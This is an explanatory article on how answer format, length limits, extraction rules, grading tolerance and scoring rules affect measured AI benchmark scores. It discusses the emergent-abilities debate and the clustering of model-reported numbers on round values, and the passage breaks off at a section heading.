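# How output precision and answer format limit measured AI capability, and how elicitation recovers it

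## How a model's answer becomes a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, most of them with known answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and governments and independent testers rely on them to judge how good a model is at mathematics, medicine or hacking. The score is usually a single percentage, which most readers take as a fact about the model.

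A benchmark score depends on both the model and how it is measured. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. When the software stopped every answer after 8 tokens (pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a digit or two), the model scored 0.08%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.18% on the same questions under the same grading rule. The 0.08% score is obviously not a measure of arithmetic skill, but it is much harder to notice when a model loses four points because it writes its fractions in an unexpected way.

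The *readout* is everything between the model and its recorded score: the required answer format, the procedure that turns probabilities into text, the extraction of an answer from that text, and the grading. *Headroom* is the difference between the recorded score and the score the same model gets with a better readout or more effort to elicit its best work.

### From probabilities to text

The tester sends a language model a prompt containing instructions, the question and sometimes a few solved examples. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Decoding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces a stop marker or the text reaches a length limit.

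The sampling temperature sets how much chance enters into each pick. If the model gives token *i* the raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, then at temperature *T* the software picks that token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At *T* = 1, the software picks each token with the probability the model gave it. Lower temperatures make the most probable token more likely to be picked. At *T* = 0.5, for example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. At *T* = 0, which testers call greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that outputs still vary at temperature zero, for instance because providers process requests in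 batches.

Decoding discards the model's probabilities and keeps only the text. Under greedy decoding, a model that puts 51% on the right digit writes the same text as a model that puts 99% on it, and a model that puts 49% on the right digit and 51% on another writes the wrong one. The discarded probabilities matter for calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. For a multiple-choice question, a tester can also skip decoding and, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, compare the probabilities of the letters A to D directly, counting the item as correct if the right letter has the highest probability. But *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that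 many commercial interfaces do not expose these probabilities, so outside testers often have only the text.

Much of that text may be reasoning, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical results showing that standard language models cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. Each extra token gives the model another pass, so a format that allows only the answer reduces the computation the model can use to reach it.

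### One question, three zeros

A benchmark might include the question *a tap drips 45 litres over 5 days; how many litres is that per hour?*, with 0.375 in the answer key. The prompt includes an instruction to finish with "The answer is" and a number. An extractor, usually a short pattern-matching rule, finds that phrase and keeps the number after it. The grader then applies exact match, which gives credit only if the extracted number equals the one in the key.

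| What the model writes | Extracted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 45 / 5 = 9 litres a day, and 9 / 24 = 0.375. The answer is 0.375. | 0.375 | 1 |
| 45 / 5 = 9 litres a day, and 9 / 24 = 0.375. The *(length limit)* | nothing | 0 |
| That is 9 litres a day, so the tap drips 3/8 of a litre an hour. | nothing | 0 |
| 45 / 5 = 9 litres a day, and 9 / 24 is about 0.38. The answer is 0.38. | 0.38 | 0 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. The second row shows a truncated answer, and truncation can affect many answers without affecting all of them. In Verma's runs, a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of the answers and gave a score of 51.55%, which looks like an ordinary result for a mediocre model. A limit of 512 tokens cut off 3.0% and gave a score of 92.04%. Models that reason at length need much higher limits. When Verma switched on the same model's reasoning mode under a 256-token limit, the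 reasoning used all 256 tokens on average, and accuracy was 8.4%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that gpt-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run on one set of science questions, and that some companies hosting open models cut answers off below the limit they advertise.

The third row is a parse failure, in which the response contains the answer but the software cannot find it. A public leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face once required every mathematics answer to appear in one fixed closing sentence. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists correct answers that received no credit because the model had written something like "So it's 1/9", and others that failed because the software could not process a percent sign. The wording of the prompt can also cause parse failures. Xu,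 Mai and Liang, in *HELM Capabilities*, a Stanford benchmark suite, traced lost answers to an official prompt that models followed in different ways. Some models put the answer letter in bold, which the official pattern did not recognise, so the team had to widen the pattern.

Changing the extractor does not solve the problem, because each rule misreads different answers. A rule that keeps the last number in the text would read the second row of the table correctly, but it would wrongly return 8 for the third. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) uses a pattern that accepts a number after "answer is", "equals" or an equals sign. In the first row, that pattern matches both 9 and 0.375, and code that keeps the first match would score a correct answer as wrong. Verma ran three such rules over the same saved set of GSM8K answers and got scores of 54.59%,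 87.87% and 90.37%.

The last row is harder to judge. If the prompt required three decimal places, 0.38 is a real mistake, but if it didn't specify precision, the zero reflects a choice by whoever wrote the grader. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, treats 22245 and 22245.00 as equal but marks 0.12 wrong when the key is 0.125. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), an answer of 543.1 million when the key is 543 million is wrong under the default rule and right under a tolerance of 0.1%. Strict rules lower some systems' scores more than others. When *WirelessBench* (2026) replaced its tolerant grading with near-exact matching, OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 68.00% to 51.82%, while an agent that checked its numbers with tools fell only from 84.64% to 79.05%. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) writes an acceptable range into the key for each question, which seems better.

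### Readouts that flatter

A readout can also give a model credit it has not earned. Suppose a model divides 9 by 23 instead of 24 because it has the length of a day wrong. It gets 0.391, which is 4.3% too high, and a grader with a 5% tolerance marks it correct. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a set of radiotherapy calculations, measured how often this happens. For each of 97 named mistakes, it computed the wrong answer the mistake would produce on 500 random versions of the problem and counted how often the grader rejected it. In one kind of calibration problem, the grader accepted every answer that left out either of two required correction factors, because the effect on the final number was within the tolerance.

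Bugs in a grader can also give credit for wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders, describes one that accepted answers off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Blind guessing also earns credit, since it gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time.

Rule-based graders of mathematics err mostly by rejecting correct answers. According to the same review, at least 99% of the answers these graders accept are correct, but they accept on average only 86% to 93% of correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found the same pattern in two widely used graders, which accepted essentially no wrong answers but rejected between 5% and 22% of correct ones, depending on the problem set. The pattern may not hold for wide numeric tolerances, multiple choice or grading by another language model.

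### From items to one number

Once every item has a score, the published figure is normally the mean. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2024) writes it as

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

where *s<sub>j</sub>*, between 0 and 1, is the score on item *j*. Even this step leaves room for choice. Suppose a benchmark has 900 history questions, of which a model gets 90% right, and 100 law questions, of which it gets 50%. Averaging over questions gives 86%; averaging the two subjects gives 70%. Biderman and colleagues report that this choice moves results by several points on MMLU, a widely used exam in 57 subjects, and that publications often leave it out. Missing grades matter as well. In Xu and colleagues' suite, where language models grade some of the answers, a badly formatted verdict from the grading model left a gap that often counted against the model under test, so the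 team switched to averaging three graders.

The mean can also estimate two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy carries more uncertainty, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. A bare percentage doesn't show which one the publisher meant. Agreed rules for reporting are still new, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

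### Ability, performance and reported score

Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished competence from performance, and Millière and Rathkopf adapt the distinction to language models. Competence, or ability, is the capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions. Performance is how closely behaviour meets that standard on a given occasion. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence by panicking. A benchmark's reported score is distinct from both, because it depends on performance and also on how answers are extracted, graded and averaged.

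The zeros in the table arise at different stages. In the truncated row, the model's output was cut off, so the tester has to run the model again with more room. In the row with 3/8, the model answered correctly but lost the point in grading, so a better grader can recover it from the saved text with little extra work. Whether it should depends on what the test is for. Someone building software that accepts only decimals has good reason to count 3/8 as a failure, but someone measuring arithmetic does not.

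Nobody observes a model's ability directly. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes to locate competence in the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text, and performance in what the model does when prompted. This approach suits some cases well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model trained only to continue text may be unable to answer a psychological test in the required format and still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different endings. The approach suits the tap question badly, because the model may give 0.375 very little probability before it has written any steps and nearly all the probability afterwards. Reading probabilities is also only a way of measuring ability, and it can fail too. Verma tested one model on 1,000 MMLU questions and got between 75.20% and 77.20%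 in three set-ups, but 21.10% in a fourth that read the letter probabilities at a position where the model was not yet giving its answer.

In practice, ability means something like the best score that any fair set-up has obtained so far. That score is a lower bound on what the model can do, as long as the set-up does not inflate it. Elicitation means raising that bound through better prompts, tools, larger budgets or light training, and it can lead testers to underestimate or overestimate ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that weak elicitation understates what a model can do, and that testers who tune their prompts on the same questions they report will fit the prompts to those questions.

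### Comparing two readouts of the same model

A three-point difference in score between two formats may be noise. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on 198 science questions with various prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, that spread is not statistically significant.

The paired test, or McNemar test, makes better use of the data when both formats cover the same questions. It ignores every item that comes out the same way twice and counts the rest: *b* items that are right only under the first format and *c* that are right only under the second. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which compares two ways of scoring the same model, gives the statistic as

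$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

and values above about 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. In a worked example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), one method fixes 8 of 20 items and breaks 1. The 11 unchanged items drop out. If the method made no difference, each of the other 9 would be a coin toss, and a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 1 would turn up about 4% of the time.

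The number of answers that changed in each direction is often more informative than the test result. When Verma raised the length limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens on 512 questions, 197 answers went from wrong to right and none went from right to wrong, as expected when a cap is removed. If a format breaks 40 items and fixes 40 others, the score stays the same and the test detects no difference, even though 80 results have changed.

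### Two meanings of quantisation

Engineers use *quantisation* to compress a model's weights, the stored numbers that define it, for example from 16 bits each to 4. This changes the model, so it affects the first link of the chain, the probabilities. Verma found that a 4-bit version of Qwen3-14B lost 0.70 points on MMLU, gained 0.61 on GSM8K and lost 3.04 on a coding test, a difference of five problems out of 164. The coding loss did not recur in a second model family. Testers need to know which version they are running, since companies that host models sometimes serve compressed ones.

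*Output quantisation*, by contrast, does not require compressing the model. A full-precision model asked to rate its confidence or an essay's quality from 0 to 100 may use only a handful of values, such as 70, 80, 85 and 90. The probabilities behind those numbers can vary much more finely than the numbers do.

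## What theory says about coarse outputs and all-or-nothing scoring

The effect of coarse numbers on a model's score depends on the scoring rule. Rounding to the nearest tenth barely worsens the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, but a coarse report about a rare event can more than double the loss under the logarithmic score. Exact-match grading of long answers can lower scores far more than coarse reporting does under either rule, since a model that gets 95% of its tokens right may score below 1%.

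### Rounding under the Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Testers average it over all questions, and lower is better. Suppose an event has probability *p* and the model reports *q*. With probability *p* the event happens and the model scores (1 − *q*)². Otherwise it scores *q*². The expected score is

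$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(p-q)^2$$

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty of the event itself, which doesn't depend on the report. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the added penalty for reporting *q* instead of *p*. If a calibrated model arrives at 0.62 but writes 0.6, its expected penalty rises by 0.0004.

To get the average cost, divide the scale into bins of width *w* and let the model report the middle of the bin. If the true probabilities spread evenly within each bin, the rounding error lies anywhere between −*w*/2 and *w*/2 with equal chance, and the average penalty is

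$$\frac{1}{w}\int_{-w/2}^{w/2}x^2\,dx=\frac{w^2}{12}$$

Rounding to tenths adds about 0.0008 to the expected Brier score, and rounding to twentieths adds about 0.0002. A perfect forecaster whose probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 has an expected score of 1/6, or about 0.167, so rounding to tenths makes its score worse by half a percent. Rounding matters only when the bins are very wide. If the forecaster can only answer 0 or 1, the bin width *w* is 1 and rounding adds 0.083, which brings its score to 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time.

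So heaping on round numbers, which the next section measures, can't explain a poor Brier score unless the gaps between those numbers are wide. But the derivation assumes that the model starts from a calibrated probability. If it doesn't, rounding can help as easily as it can hurt. For example, if the true probability is 0.7, a model that arrives at 0.66 and rounds to 0.7 removes its error.

The Brier score gives especially small penalties for errors on rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% for every coin flip scores about 0.125. A forecaster that says 5% for every rare event but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips scores about 0.1, and looks better because lower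 scores are better. If a benchmark reports only the average Brier score, a model's ability to tell a 0.4% chance from a 5% chance will hardly affect its result.

### Rounding under the logarithmic score

The logarithmic score charges a forecaster the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened: −ln *q* if the event occurs and −ln(1 − *q*) if it does not. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Reporting *q* when the true probability is *p* adds an expected cost of

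$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

For small errors, this is roughly (*p* − *q*)² / [2*p*(1 − *p*)], the Brier penalty divided by twice the event's variance. The divisor is tiny when *p* is near 0 or 1, so the same error gets a much larger penalty there than in the middle of the scale.

| True probability | Reported | Added Brier score | Added log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
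| 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.0021 | 0.037 |
| 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.00004 | 0.002 |
| 0.004 | 0 | 0.00002 | infinite |

The second row describes a model that never reports a probability below 5%. Reporting the true probability of 0.004 has an expected loss of 0.026 nats, because the event sometimes happens. Reporting 0.05 instead adds 0.037 nats, which brings the total to well over twice the unavoidable loss. Under the Brier score, this error adds slightly less loss than the error in the first row.

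The last row shows a model that rounds down to zero. Its loss is zero when the event does not happen, which is the usual case, but a single occurrence makes the loss infinite. Over 500 independent questions with a probability of 0.004 each, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 87%. Testers can keep the loss finite by replacing 0 with a small number, but the result then depends on the number they choose. An occurrence adds 6.9 nats if the replacement is 0.001 and 13.8 if it is 0.000001. For tail risks, then, the values a model can give near 0 and 1 matter more than how finely it divides the middle of the range.

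### When a cautious report scores better

Everything so far assumes that the answer key is right. Errors in the key limit the accuracy a model can score (see the section on audits) and change which probabilities earn the best logarithmic score. Paleka and colleagues consider a case where each recorded outcome is flipped with probability *η*. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the forecaster knows them exactly. If it reports them, its expected logarithmic loss is ½ + *η*.

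Now let the forecaster clamp its reports, which means moving anything below some level *t* up to *t* and anything above 1 − *t* down to 1 − *t*. The expected loss becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\eta-t(1+2\eta)-\ln(1-t)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best level and the gain over honest reporting:

$$t^*=\frac{2\eta}{1+2\eta},\qquad \text{gain}=2\eta-\ln(1+2\eta)$$

The gain is positive for any amount of noise below one half. Paleka and colleagues mention earlier work in which automated resolution of forecasting questions was wrong 1% to 5% of the time. At 5% noise, the best clamp is about 0.09 and lowers the loss by 0.005 nats per question. At 1% noise, the best clamp is about 0.02 and lowers the loss by only 0.0002 nats.

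Those savings are small because few questions in this example have extreme probabilities. The effect is much larger in a set full of rare events. If 2% of recorded outcomes are wrong, the earlier event with probability 0.004 has about a 2.4% chance of being recorded as "yes", mostly because of errors. Reporting the true probability of 0.004 then has an expected loss of 0.136 nats, compared with 0.121 for the coarse report of 0.05. The coarse report therefore scores better, although it would score worse if every outcome were recorded correctly.

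A forecaster can do better than clamping by reporting the probability that the key records a yes, which minimizes the expected logarithmic loss. Here that probability is 0.024, and the loss is 0.113. A forecaster that knows the noise rate *η* can compute this probability as *η* + (1 − 2*η*)*p*. So if a model avoids values below 2%, a tester can't tell from the scores alone whether the model lacks finer values or has good reason to expect errors in the key.

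### The smallest error that *k* values allow

The same reasoning gives a lower limit on error for a model that uses only a few distinct numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, needed such a limit for a test of consistency. They gave a model a number from 0 to 100, asked it to express that number as a probability in a word or phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number the word or phrase stood for. The error is the distance between the first number and the last. A model that answers only 25, 50, 75 or 95 can't return 43, however consistent it is.

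Suppose a model uses *k* distinct values. The best it can do is to divide the scale into *k* equal bins of width 100/*k* and report each midpoint. Within a bin the distance to the midpoint runs evenly from 0 to half the width, so its average is a quarter of the width:

$$\text{floor}(k)=\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{100}{k}=\frac{25}{k}$$

The error floor is 6.25 points with four values, 2.5 with ten and 1.25 with twenty. With one value (*k* = 1), it is 25 points, the same error as a model that always answers 50.

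The formula assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over the whole scale, that the model places its values as well as possible, and that it always picks the nearest one. Real models don't meet the last two assumptions. The values 25, 50, 75 and 95 leave a wide gap at the bottom of the scale, so even a model that always picks the nearest value has an average error of about 7.4 instead of 6.25. If the inputs aren't spread evenly, the minimum error can be below 25/*k*. A forecaster whose questions all have probabilities near 10% or near 90% needs only two values to do well.

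Petridis and colleagues compared the floor with the observed error for 19 models, using 150 round trips for each.

| Model | Distinct values (*k*) | Floor | Observed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.78 | 5.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 23 | 1.09 | 8.27 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 |

GPT-5.4 comes closest to its error floor, and the shortage of values could account for about half of its error. For most of the other models, it accounts for much less. Gemma4 8B, a small open model from Google, uses more than twice as many values as GPT-5.4 but has four times the error, because it uses the same words to mean different things. Mistral-7B does worse than a model that always answers 50.

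These floors are approximate. The 150 trials used only 26 different starting numbers, so a model with 26 well-chosen values could return every one exactly, yet the formula gives it a floor of almost 1. An inconsistent model also tends to produce more distinct values over repeated trials, which lowers its floor and makes its excess error look larger. Still, the gaps for the weaker models are more than 20 points, far more than either problem could cause.

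### Exact match on long answers

Rounding lowers every score slightly, but exact-match scoring can reduce a score to almost zero, because an answer with even one wrong token gets no credit. If a model gets each token right with probability *a*, independently of the others, it gets all *L* tokens of an answer right with probability *a<sup>L</sup>*.

| Accuracy per token | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
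|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

In the last column, raising per-token accuracy from 95% to 99% lifts the exact-match score from almost nothing to more than a third, while the expected number of wrong tokens, *L*(1 − *a*), falls only from five to one. A tester who sees only the exact-match score would think the 95% model was hopeless.

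The formula assumes that token errors are independent, which is false for language models. At 99% accuracy per token and 100 tokens per answer, it gives an exact-match score of 37%, but the actual score could be anywhere from zero, if every answer contains exactly one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in 1% of answers. *L* is also hard to define for a reasoning answer. The grader compares only the final number, which may be three tokens long, but the model may correct a mistake in an earlier step or carry it through to the end.

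Whether the low score is unfair also depends on the task. If a program has to run, it is fair to fail a version with one wrong character in a hundred. Partial credit can still show how close the model is, and therefore how much a slightly better model, or the same model with a chance to check its work, might gain.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

This arithmetic is central to a debate about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one example, a test of short additions, subtractions and multiplications, OpenAI's GPT-3 models score close to zero until they reach 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and then the score jumps. If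 abilities do arrive like this, tests on today's models give little warning of what the next ones will do.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring. They start from cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next token, which falls smoothly as models grow. If the loss per token is *ℓ*, accuracy per token is e<sup>−*ℓ*</sup>, and exact-match accuracy for an answer of *L* tokens is roughly e<sup>−*Lℓ*</sup>. A family of models whose accuracy per token improves steadily from 90% to 99.9% would produce the last column of the table above, where the ability seems to appear suddenly.

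They tested this on four GPT-3 models of different sizes, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they graded the answers by exact match, accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. Regrading the same answers by token edit distance (the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to reach the correct answer) turned the jump into a steady improvement. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as *a<sup>L</sup>* predicts.

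For other models, the analysis had to rely on published results, mainly from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, which checks whether the model's most probable option is correct. That share also depends on how many BIG-Bench tasks use those metrics, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. A more direct test used LaMDA, a family of Google models whose outputs were public. On tasks where LaMDA's performance jumped under the multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score.

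Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose. They took small image-reconstruction networks whose error fell smoothly with size and counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cutoff. With the right cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to emerge. This shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the reported jumps. The paper explicitly does not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities.

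#### Evidence from partial credit and cross-entropy

Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric explanation and found it incomplete. In their appendix, they examine six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's performance jumped. On all six, cross-entropy improved across the small models while the ordinary score stayed near chance. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues, because the small models were improving in a way the ordinary score didn't measure.

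Other results in the appendix suggest the opposite. On three tasks with written answers, the jump remained under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with the reference. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that both metrics fall sharply when the error rate per token rises only a little. BLEU multiplies together the overlap for single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, so an answer scores zero if none of its four-word runs match the reference. A three-word answer therefore scores zero even if it is perfect.

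The results on the three multiple-choice tasks are harder to explain away. Wei and colleagues plotted the probability of the correct option separately from the probabilities of the wrong ones. As the small models grew, the average log-probability rose for both, and the models gave fewer probabilities close to 0 or 1. That change improves cross-entropy whether or not the model can identify the correct answer. The probabilities of the correct and incorrect options diverged only at a certain model size, where accuracy also rose substantially. So at least part of the smooth improvement in cross-entropy came from reduced overconfidence rather than from learning the task.

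#### Evidence from training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made a similar point in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens and tested copies saved during training on 12 datasets. They plotted scores against pre-training loss (the average cross-entropy on the training text) rather than model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about the same.

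Scores improved steadily from the start on eight of the datasets. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K), they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

To check whether the metric caused the flat stretch, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability of the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, which looks like the smooth progress that Schaeffer and colleagues predict. But these questions have four options, and the version of the Brier score for several options sums the squared error over all of them. A model that knows nothing and gives each option 25% scores

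$$(1-0.25)^2+3\times0.25^2=0.75$$

Before the threshold, the models scored no better than 0.75. They started out confidently wrong and moved towards an even guess, so the improvement in their score did not reflect any knowledge of the answers.

This seems to be the strongest evidence against a purely metric explanation, because it shows that a continuous measure can improve while the ability is still absent. However, Du and colleagues applied the continuous measures to only two datasets, both multiple choice, and scores climbed gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. The probability of the final letter may also hide progress, even though it is a continuous measure. If a question requires three facts, a model that has learned two of them may still have to guess.

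*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models differing only in their random training seed can cluster into two groups, one that has an ability and one that lacks it, and that these clusters remain under continuous measures. When only one model is compared at each size, a jump between sizes might therefore partly reflect which group each model fell into.

The studies suggest that exact match exaggerates how suddenly abilities appear, especially on long answers, but that some abilities do have a flat stretch before they improve. A low score on an all-or-nothing metric looks the same whether the ability is improving gradually or is still flat. A tester can use a finer metric to tell these cases apart only if they also work out what a model with no knowledge would score on it.

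### What a score of zero rules out

A test of *n* questions can't measure a success rate much smaller than 1/*n*. Schaeffer and colleagues call this limit the test's resolution and give it as a second reason why small models seem to lack an ability completely.

To see what a zero does rule out, suppose the model has a success rate of *p*. The chance of no successes in *n* independent questions is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest *p* for which this chance is still at least 5% satisfies

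$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A model that answers none of 100 questions correctly could still have a success rate of up to about 3%, and with none correct out of 1,000, the rate could be up to about 0.3%. If some questions are harder than others, these limits still hold for the average success rate.

A model can have a low success rate even when its per-token accuracy is high. If errors fall at random, so that the success rate is *a<sup>L</sup>*, a 3% success rate corresponds to about 50% accuracy per token for five-token answers and 96.5% for 100-token answers. A model that gets 96% of tokens right has a reasonable chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions with 100-token answers.

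The rule also assumes that the questions fail independently. If the extractor can't read the model's answer format, all 100 answers will fail for the same reason, and we can't use the score of zero to limit how often the model was right. The 3/*n* bound applies only to the success rate under that readout.

The problem is worse on a multiple-choice test, because the score to beat is the guessing rate instead of zero. If a model guesses on 32 questions with four options each, its score has a mean of 25% and a standard error of almost 8 percentage points. A test of that size could not reliably detect a real improvement from 25% to 30%. One of the tasks that Wei and colleagues analysed had only 32 questions, and they note that this may have added noise.

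Testers can add questions, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for arithmetic, but for most benchmarks new questions are expensive. They can instead sample more answers to the questions they have. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu and colleagues (2023) propose sampling answers to a question until one is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so a model that needs about 10,000 attempts has a success rate of about 0.01%. They call the resolution infinite because the number of questions doesn't limit how small a rate the tester can measure.

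The practical limit is the number of attempts required. The relative error of the estimate is about 1/√*r* after *r* successes, so measuring a rate to within 10% takes about 100 successes. At a success rate of 0.01%, that means a million attempts. The method also needs an automatic grader that almost never accepts a wrong answer. If the grader wrongly accepts one answer in 10,000, a model that can't do the task will appear to have a success rate of 0.01%. Lucky guesses can also make a model look capable. A model that picks four-digit numbers at random will hit the right one about once in 9,000 attempts, so a tiny success rate on such a task is evidence of ability only if it is clearly higher than that.

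Repeated sampling also requires a temperature above zero, since greedy decoding would return much the same answer each time. It therefore measures how often a randomly sampled answer is right, which can differ from the score under greedy decoding. It differs too from pass@*k*, which counts a question as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds (see the section on elicitation experiments). A success rate of 0.01% is almost useless to someone making a single attempt, but a tester can see it rise to 0.1% and then 1% across a family of models while a benchmark of 100 questions may still show zero.

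## How coarse models' reported numbers are

Language models mostly write round numbers when a tester asks them for a score or a probability. The rounding probably makes most of them only slightly less accurate, because their errors are much larger than the gaps between the values they use. The choice of scale seems to matter more. When a model grades other models' answers, changing the scale can move the average score it gives the same answers by up to ten points.

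### Heaping in scores and confidences

Heaping is the clustering of reported numbers on round values. In *Reasoning-Intensive Regression*, Tchuindjo and Khattab (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 incorrect solutions to maths problems and asked how far through the text the first error came, on a scale from 0 to 10. The decimal endings of the true positions were spread roughly evenly, but 63.1% of GPT-4.1's predictions and 86.5% of GPT-5's ended in .00 or .50, compared with the 2% expected if every two-digit ending were equally likely.

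Rounding can explain very little of the error on this task, although Tchuindjo and Khattab argue that this grid undermines precision. If GPT-5 rounded every prediction to the nearest half, that would add about 0.02 to the mean squared error, by the formula in the previous section. They divide squared error by the variance of the true values, so a model that always predicts the average scores 1, and lower is better. GPT-5 scored 0.77 with a basic prompt. If the true positions are spread evenly over the scale, their variance is about 8.3, and rounding contributes only 0.0025 of that 0.77. GPT-5 also did much better than GPT-4.1, which scored 1.59 even though it gave finer numbers.

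On another task, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 at comparing two answers to a question on a scale from −2 to 2. GPT-5's scores bunched around zero while the human scores spread out, which was a bigger problem than coarseness. GPT-5 gave the same number three times in a row for more than half of the questions, and its averages over three attempts fell on values such as −1, −1/3, 0 and 1/3, as averages of whole numbers would. But the true scores were also averages, taken over three human judges. If those judges also used whole numbers, the true scores were multiples of a third too, and the coarseness of GPT-5's scores did no harm.

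Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, found heaping in stated confidence too. They asked two open models from 2024, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, to rate their confidence in each word of a translation from 0 to 1. Both models gave only multiples of 0.1. About 97% of Aya23's ratings were multiples of 0.2, so in practice it used a six-point scale.

The same study tried a scale that had only six points by design. The models chose between phrases running from "very uncertain" to "very certain", which the researchers converted to 0, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The average gap between stated confidence and the share of text that was correct fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for Aya23 and from 0.24 to 0.09 for Llama3-70B. This doesn't mean that coarser scales are better, because most of the text was correct and Llama3-70B tended to understate its confidence, so the phrases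 may have helped by landing higher on the scale. Phrases and numbers identified the wrong words about equally well. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that these models were held back by having too few values.

### The same answers on thirteen scales

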